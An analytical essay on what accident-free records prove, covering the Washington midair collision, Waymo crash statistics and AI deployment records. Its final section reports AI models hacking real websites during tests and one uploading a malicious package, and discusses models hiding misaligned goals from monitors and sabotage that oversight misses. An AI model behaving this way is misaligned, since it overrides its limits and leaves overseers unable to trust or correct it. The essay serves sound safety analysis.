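Several events in the run's last two years came close to ending it. On 13 January 2023 an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway at New York's Kennedy airport without permission while a Delta 737 was accelerating towards it. A controller cancelled the take-off, and the Delta crew stopped roughly 1,000 feet short. Three weeks later, in fog at Austin, Texas, a controller cleared a FedEx 767 to land and a Southwest 737 to take off on the same runway. The controller could not see either aircraft, and the airport had no ground radar. The FedEx crew noticed the other jet and climbed away, passing within 200 feet of it.

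The near-collision at Austin could have killed all 128 people on the Southwest flight, but in the accident record the flight counts as a safe departure, the same as a flight that was never in danger.

The FAA appointed an independent safety review team under Michael Huerta, its former head. The team reported in November 2023 that a shortage of controllers, ageing equipment and unreliable funding were reducing the margin of safety, and that the current level of safety could not last without changes. It recommended steadier funding, more controllers and faster replacement of old systems. The team based these findings on the conditions that keep aircraft apart, at a time when the number of fatal accidents was no cause for alarm.

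Airlines, airports and the FAA then concentrated on runways. The FAA classed just over twenty runway incursions as serious in 2023 and fewer than ten in 2024, a bigger drop than chance usually produces. But the crash that ended the sixteen-year run was a midair collision a few hundred feet above the Potomac River.

### A helicopter route under a landing path

Helicopter Route 4, which had a ceiling of 200 feet, followed the east bank of the Potomac past Washington National Airport. Airliners landing on runway 33 descended across the route. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent, with less separation if it flew further from the bank.

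Helicopters could not hold their height that precisely. The permitted errors in an older helicopter's altimeter can add up to more than 100 feet, and the standards for pilots allow them to stray another 100 feet either way. In radar data from 2024 and early 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on this part of the route went above the limit at some point. The helicopter that hit flight 5342 was at about 278 feet, but its crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet lower and believed they were within the limit.

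The remaining protection was visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. No minimum distance then applies. Without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, so they would often have had to hold helicopters back. Pilots and controllers came to use visual separation routinely, and one army instructor said he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it.

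One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners on the night of the collision, and he was responsible for 12 aircraft 90 seconds before the impact. He had asked flight 5342 to switch to runway 33, which only 5–7% of northbound arrivals used. The helicopter crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have told them where the airliner was heading, and a brief press of their own microphone button blocked an instruction to pass behind it. They said twice that they had the airliner in sight, but were probably looking at another one. The airliner's collision-avoidance system gave a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the impact. It could not issue an instruction to climb, because its designers had disabled such instructions below 900 feet to prevent unnecessary ones near airports.

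The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route first in its statement of probable cause. It then lists the FAA's failure to review routes and data or act on recommendations, and the system's excessive reliance on visual separation. It also names the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors.

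### 15,214 close approaches

Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In that period, an airliner and a helicopter came close together 15,214 times, meaning less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically (ALXnow, *NTSB recommends permanent changes to DCA helicopter routes after fatal crash*, 2025). On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

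That is one close approach for every 62 take-offs or landings, and a very close one every two weeks. Most of the 15,214 were legal and many were probably harmless, since two crews who can see each other may safely pass half a mile apart. The 85 are more telling. A regional jet and a helicopter of this size collide if their centres pass within about 65 feet horizontally and 21 feet vertically. If the 85 pairs had passed at random positions within the larger limits, the share colliding would have been

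65/1,500 × 21/200 ≈ 0.0045

or one in 220. At 85 very close approaches in 39 months, that implies a collision about every eight years. Pilots usually did see each other and steer apart, so the real risk was lower. But if their vigilance prevented nine collisions in ten, the airport could still expect one every 80 years or so, which is a great deal for one helicopter corridor. The calculation is crude and needs only figures that the FAA's systems could have supplied before the accident.

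Other sources also showed the danger, although their counts differed. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted and that the term had no standard definition. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend about 15 times a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. Pilots reported 85 close calls with helicopters to their airlines between February 2020 and October 2024, which matches the radar count only by coincidence.

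### Who held the data, and why nobody acted

Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, describes what each organisation knew.

| Organisation | What it had | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic branch | Automatic counts of close approaches, radar tracks, and reports from pilots and controllers | Looked mainly for broken rules |
| ASIAS, the shared national system | Pilots' reports, and access to data on distances between aircraft | Did not actively monitor the distances |
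| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and collision-avoidance alerts | Reviewed them, without access to the FAA's distance data |
| US Army | No flight-data monitoring for helicopters, and no reports of near collisions around Washington | Took no part in ASIAS |
| Controllers in the airport tower | Daily experience of the route | Proposed moving or closing it |

The FAA had the most information and misread it. Its automatic system produced 874 preliminary reports of possible danger around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. They judged whether anyone had broken a rule, and visual separation allowed very close passes, so they treated a safe outcome as a reason to close the file. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines did the same.

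After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided at the same spot in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. Members said higher management never explained why it did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because "hotspot" was a term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any.

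A 2023 proposal to reduce arrivals went no further because, a manager said, it was "too political". Controllers described their job as making it work. Each day they succeeded gave their superiors another reason to leave the traffic unchanged, much as each year without a failure had encouraged Alaska Airlines to grease its MD-83s less often.

The helicopter operators often did not know they had been involved, because an alert triggered by a helicopter reaches only the airliner's crew and the FAA had no process for telling the other party. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. This supports Macrae's view that incident data can prevent accidents if they reach somebody who asks what protection remained. The Washington case also weakens the claim that very safe systems give no warning before an accident, since there were many warnings, which the people with the authority to move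 the route did not recognize as such.

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision. In March 2025 the NTSB called the arrangement an "intolerable risk", and three days later the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The NTSB's investigation led to 50 further recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

### The record since the collision

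On 17 February 2025, less than three weeks after the collision, an Endeavor Air regional jet hit the runway hard at Toronto, lost a wing and rolled onto its back. All 80 people on board survived, so a count of fatal accidents omits the crash, serious as it was. Eleven days earlier, a Bering Air Cessna on a scheduled flight in Alaska had crashed, killing all ten people on board. The count omits that crash because small commuter aircraft operate under Part 135 of the regulations, and it omits the loss of UPS flight 2976 in November because the plane carried cargo.

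The same care applies to 2026. PBS News' *Evidence suggests parts of jet broke off before Florida crash* (2026) reports that a private jet appears to have been breaking up before it hit the ground on 1 November. A private jet crash is not direct evidence about airline safety. Another year of airline flights would also change the bound only slightly. Adding about eight million flights to the total for 2025 would move it from one in 30 million to one in 32 million with no new crash, or to one in 24 million with one.

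### A low average and a dangerous runway

The sixteen years without a fatal crash were evidence that the average flight was very safe. The collision did not refute this, because one crash in 143 million flights is still a very low rate. But it was a mistake to assume that the average applied to every airport and route.

Washington National had about 145,000 commercial landings a year. If 7% of them used runway 33, that runway had about 10,000 landings a year, or 160,000 over the sixteen years. By the rule of three, 160,000 landings without a collision support an upper bound of one in 53,000 on the chance of a collision per landing. That bound is more than 800 times weaker than the national bound of one in 45 million.

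Suppose each landing on runway 33 carried a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a helicopter. The airport would have had a collision every ten years on average, with a 20% chance of none in sixteen years. US airlines make about 8.5 million flights a year, so the danger would have added only one crash per 85 million flights to the national crash rate, too little for a regulator watching that rate to notice.

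The same could be true elsewhere. After the collision, the FAA used data on the distances between aircraft to examine other US airports with charted helicopter routes and found further hazards that needed correcting.

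## Judging driverless cars by the miles they have driven

The same checks can be applied to a learned system in driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in more than ten American cities. Its software learned much of its driving from data, so engineers cannot compare every rule it follows with a written requirement. But they can calculate the cars' crashes per mile. Road crashes are far more common than airline crashes, so a useful record builds up sooner.

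### 275 million miles without a death

Before any such fleet existed, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

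A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years without a fatal crash to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, proving it would take far longer, because they would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of doing so. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

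Their calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, a safety researcher objected that nobody would develop a driverless car without other grounds for confidence, but still found strong safety claims hard to prove.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. At the company's stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, they passed 275 million in July and had driven about 360 million by early December.

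Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Shaban reported that nobody blamed the Waymo. The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. In the third, in Dallas, another car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

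Waymo's cars had been in three fatal crashes in the roughly 310 million miles driven by then. That is about one per 100 million miles, close to the human death rate of 1.09. The 95% upper bound is 2.5 per 100 million, more than twice the human rate. To bring the bound down to 1.09, Waymo would need to drive about 711 million miles in total without a fourth fatal crash, which would take until 2028 at its present pace. Leaving out crashes that Waymo did not cause would be fair only if the human figure also left out drivers who were not to blame. The national rate is also a rough standard, because it covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths.

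Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating crashes that humans caused cannot show whether driverless cars would cause new kinds of crash.

### Injury crashes compared with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to give a clearer answer. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human benchmark comes from 2023 crash and mileage records for the same counties, adjusted for where and when Waymo's cars drive.

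| Crashes per mile | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

The reduction varies a good deal with the kind of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted crashes into eleven groups after 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since extended the counts to June 2026. The main groups of injury crashes are:

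| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them, because Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that an independent study found driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Each rear-end collision has a car in front and a car behind, so human drivers would have been in front in about 85 of the 169 rear-end collisions expected of them. Waymo's cars therefore seem to get hit from behind about as often as cars driven by humans. Most of their advantage comes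 from avoiding crashes that the car's own driving can prevent.

Waymo's figures imply about three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, with a confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe were probably two of the three, so it would be wrong to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

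### Whether the comparison is fair

Critics argue that the average human driver is too low a standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect on present traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It can partly answer the critics by comparing its cars with newer human-driven ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

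Another objection is that Waymo chooses easier roads. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The published comparisons leave out freeway driving by both humans and Waymo, and none of the cities gets much snow. Within those cities, however, Waymo drives in harder conditions than the average driver. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were at least twice the overall average, and that Waymo's cars drove a larger share of their miles late at night and in dense districts than people do. People who drove at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

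Waymo also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that it assumes are not reported to the police. The next table shows how much the 82% reduction depends on these choices. The figure for better drivers is an assumption.

| Change to the comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| No allowance for where and when Waymo drives | 69–75% |
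| Human drivers who crash half as often as average | 64% |
| All three changes | 9–25% |

Most of the advantage disappears only if all three changes are right. The first two are hard to defend, because many crashes by human drivers go unreported and driving at 2 a.m. is more dangerous.

Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone.

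Waymo's own researchers wrote the main studies, so outside confirmation matters. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the range for that reduction is about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

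The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Streetsblog USA suggests that differences in what the police record may explain San Francisco's result. That is plausible, because injuries are more likely to be recorded than dents, and Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injuries there.

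The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which no other company publishes. If Waymo had overstated its miles by a tenth, an 82% reduction would be 80%, so only a very large error would change the conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the method cannot show how often the cars crash.

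### New software and new cities

Waymo's totals combine miles driven by many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in road safety research and says that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics. How much it would weaken them depends on the outcome being measured.

The software that Waymo used between 20 August and 5 November 2025 drove roughly 30 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 113 injury crashes in that distance, and Waymo, at its average rate, would have had 20. That count alone would show a reduction of between 73% and 89%. Eleven weeks are therefore enough to check whether a new version still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But 30 million miles without a fatal crash would still leave an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate.

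By this measure, Waymo's move into new cities has gone well so far. Human drivers' injury crash rates in the five areas range from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86, including in Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven the fewest miles. This is some reason to expect similar results in the next warm American city. It is a weaker guide to Denver, where it snows, or to London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. Waymo plans to operate in all three. It is also adapting the sixth generation of its driving system, already in service, to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

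### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop arm to let children cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software Waymo released on 20 August. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and released corrected software on 5 November. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all 3,067 affected cars had the correction by 17 November. Waymo issued the formal recall in December.

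Every car ran the same program, so one release gave the whole fleet the fault, as happened with the Airbus A320s that month. Another release could correct it within days, but finding the fault and writing the correction took much longer. The first recorded event came 33 days after the faulty release, and the corrected software came 44 days after that.

By January, Austin's school district knew of 20 times that school year when a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. GovTech quotes the district's complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". An illegal pass doesn't add to the crash count if the car hits no one, so the rate of injury crashes could stay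 excellent throughout. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a car may drive for days without meeting a stopped school bus. Dividing the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped buses the cars met would give a useful rate.

### Freeway closures and other recalls

Waymo recalled software in May 2025 because its cars were hitting chains and gates across roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*). In spring 2026 it issued another recall after an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road it could not cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). In June it recalled 3,871 cars because some had driven into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

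The freeway problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent remedy for the 4,488 cars it had recalled. A second recall that month covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing.

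The three cases on 9 November also show why the usual statistics can mislead when cars share a program. The three cars apparently drove into the same construction zone, and they all ran software that misread it. This is a simpler explanation than chance. At the earlier rate of eight cases in 37 days, three or more would happen by chance on a given day about once in 700 days, and the chance of at least one such day in a 40-day period is about one in 18.

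### What the miles support by December 2026

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on city streets in the areas compared. The evidence that they have fewer serious-injury crashes is also good, although it rests on a very small number of crashes. The count of deaths cannot yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The record also does not support a similar claim about freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison and its cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes.

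Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by reviewing a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. It uses the crash comparison only afterwards, as a check. The software that drove past school buses presumably passed that review, so a low crash rate is not enough to show that the review catches dangerous behaviour.

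## Judging AI models by their deployment record

Waymo's cars do one job, and people broadly agree on what a crash is. A general-purpose AI model may draft letters, answer medical questions, write software and operate other programs, and it can fail differently at each. Its deployment record, meaning its use in the world and the failures observed there, grows much faster than that of any fleet of cars or aircraft. Developers now cite such records as part of the case that their next model will be safe.

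### The argument as Anthropic makes it

The *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026 by the American AI company Anthropic, concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. "Sabotage" here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic was mainly concerned with "coherent misaligned goals", meaning dangerous aims that a model would pursue consistently across many kinds of task and would hide when it had the opportunity.

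The argument from experience has four steps:

1. People used earlier Claude models widely, including for work with fairly high stakes.
2. If any of those models had been pursuing such goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody did, so Anthropic's training methods tend to produce models without such goals.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the same conclusion to apply to it.

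This argument resembles Downer's account of design stability in airliners, with similar training in place of similar engineering. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could use it to declare all future models safe in advance. The argument works only if the earlier model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and if people looked hard for warning signs and could see clearly how that model was being used. Someone who tampered with the training data could also change a model's behaviour even if Anthropic changed nothing else.

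Anthropic also admitted that a model might "decide that it cannot afford to risk getting caught". Such a model would do nothing wrong, or only things that went unnoticed for months, so its clean record would not be enough evidence of good behaviour. A calculation with invented starting probabilities shows why.

| Possibility | Probability before the record | Chance of a clean record | Probability after the record |
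|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous goals | 90% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Dangerous goals, carelessly pursued | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous goals, carefully hidden | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The deployment record almost rules out a harmful model that acts carelessly, but it provides no evidence against one that carefully hides its goals, because that model would leave the same record as a harmless one. Anthropic argued that current models were very unlikely to hide their goals this carefully without less successful attempts giving them away first. It also relied on tests of whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals at all. The case against a careful model therefore depends on what the model can do, and a longer record adds little to it.

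### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of this risk has changed as its models have become more capable.

| Date | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
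| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). They also argued that the rating would apply to future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments.

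In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the February rating, and it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is a short record on its own. By the rule of three, a month without a major incident supports an upper bound of three a month.

In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic gave the deployment record less weight in judging Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between earlier models. It still counted the record as some evidence, because the parts of training that matter most for a model's goals had not changed as much.

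Anthropic (2026) originally rated the risk "low" in the summary of its technical document on Mythos 5 but "very low" in the main text. It corrected the summary in June.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026, the deployment record is a smaller part of the argument than before, and the argument is longer. Experience with earlier models is one of the report's four grounds for thinking that unknown, severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The argument from the record also depends on this claim, because a model able to hide its failures could leave a clean record.

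According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its separate claims implied a very low risk but chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. It was reasonable to base the new rating on uncertainty rather than on a count of accidents. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's example of a new aircraft system, almost all the risk came from the small chance that the assessment was wrong. But Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk.

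METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October and was a fairly light assessment based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but removed none. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

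Jurkovic and colleagues supported Anthropic's conclusion but not much of its reasoning. If today's models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their good record is little evidence that models that could cause one will be safe.

### What counts as a failure

Aviation bodies disagree about whether a broken arm makes an event an accident. There is much less agreement about AI models, even in serious cases. The February assessment of Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April assessment of Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes", so the two ratings do not measure quite the same risk.

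Public databases have a similar problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), records the publication of Anthropic's August assessment, with a summary written by AI. A company that publishes its concerns can therefore have more entries than one that keeps them private. Anyone using such a database to estimate a failure rate would first have to separate events from news about risks.

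Developers must also decide what an event is evidence of. Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that mistakenly gave them access to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that such incidents came from a configuration error and were not a sign that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

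Anthropic's analysis of its cybersecurity incidents found misalignment in one involving Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Configuration error and misalignment can both be part of the explanation, since the error can give a model an opportunity and the model's behaviour can determine what happens next. But if the developer classifies the event only as a configuration error, the record of misaligned behaviour will omit it. Boeing made a comparable mistake when it treated each reported break in an MD-11 bearing as harmless.

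### Failures that leave no trace

A count is complete only if somebody notices the failures. Anthropic uses classifiers, or filters, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, the filters were not working on chats with the company's contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced these safeguards, until April 2026. <br>

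In February, nine months into that period, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters among its safeguards.

A count of harmful events would not have revealed the gap, because a filter does nothing visible in an ordinary chat. Similarly, the 737 MAX 9 with missing bolts flew normally for two months. If none of the 133 million chats caused harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one harmful chat in 44 million. But that bound applies to contractors, who had presumably come to do paid work. It provides very little evidence about people trying to build a weapon, whom the filters are meant to stop.

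Mowshowitz describes another late discovery. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at its rival OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Before that review, the record of zero hacks would have supported an upper bound on the hacking rate of one in 47,000 runs. With three hacks, the bound is one in 18,000. These were tests, not ordinary use, but Anthropic also relies on after-the-fact monitoring for the models its staff use every day.

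A huge deployment record can provide little evidence of safety if most of the exposure is irrelevant and monitoring misses failures. Suppose a model has had a billion conversations with no known sabotage, but only one in 100,000 gave it a real opportunity. The relevant exposure is then 10,000 conversations. If monitoring would have caught only a tenth of the attempts, the record is equivalent to 1,000 fully observed opportunities, and the upper bound on the sabotage rate is one attempt per 330 opportunities. Monitoring may also be least likely to catch the attempts that matter most, because a model able to do serious damage may be better at concealing it.

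### Incident reporting in law

Pilots, airlines and manufacturers report failures to authorities under rules built up over decades. The rules for reporting AI model failures are new and focus on harm that has already happened.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

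- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

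Only the last kind is a precursor. Eleven months without a working filter does not appear to qualify, and hacking a website without injuring anyone would qualify only if it involved such deception. US aviation law is much broader, since it requires manufacturers to report events such as an engine failure even if everyone lands safely.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrections to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It gives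 developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if no one has been hurt yet.

Companies also report some events voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Other developers can learn from these reports, as pilots can learn from another airline's account of a narrow escape. But readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the six cases, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and readers do not know how many similar events it saw or how much the models were used in that time.

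Some proposals for AI incident reporting borrow directly from aviation. Kris Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss: Look to the skies* (2023) argues that databases built from press coverage record harms too late, and recommends voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting of near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, proposes combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

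Reports about AI models would be harder to keep confidential than aviation reports. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could still have sent it. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen employees know about a particular training failure, so legal protection for the person reporting would matter more than anonymity. AI companies do have the advantage of being able to record nearly everything a model does on their own systems. Anyone who examines these logs could count the events and measure how much the model was used, as airlines do with flight-data monitoring.

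Reliable accounts of single events matter too. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Painter told the senators that policymakers needed factual information about what people had observed AI systems doing. Aviation has accident investigators with legal powers to establish such facts, while legislators studying AI still depend largely on companies' disclosures and invited experts.

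### A billion clean conversations

If the count is complete, a billion conversations without a certain kind of failure support an upper bound of three failures per billion conversations, and a longer record without such a failure would lower the bound. Three per billion is a small risk for one user, but at a billion conversations a day it still allows three failures a day.

| Time without a failure, at a billion conversations a day | 95% upper bound per conversation | Failures a year at that bound |
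|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 330 million | 1,095 |
| 30 days | 1 in 10 billion | 37 |
| 1 year | 1 in 122 billion | 3 |
| 4 years | 1 in 487 billion | 0.75 |

The last column would be the same for a million conversations a day or a trillion. More conversations lower the upper bound on the failure rate per conversation, but they also create more chances of failure, and the two effects cancel out. A period without failures is still consistent with up to about three failures in the next period of the same length and use, or about six if use doubles.

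The rate of failures that would be catastrophic for the whole world is therefore best measured per year. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the public has used models of this kind for about four years. Four years without such a catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 a year, or about a 53% chance of at least one in the next year. The 53% is not an estimate, and there are other reasons to think the risk is far lower, but the record alone cannot exclude it. Supporting a bound of one catastrophe in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without one. For most of the four years, the models in use were also much weaker than today's. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only eight months ago, and eight months without a catastrophe support an upper bound of 4.5 a year.

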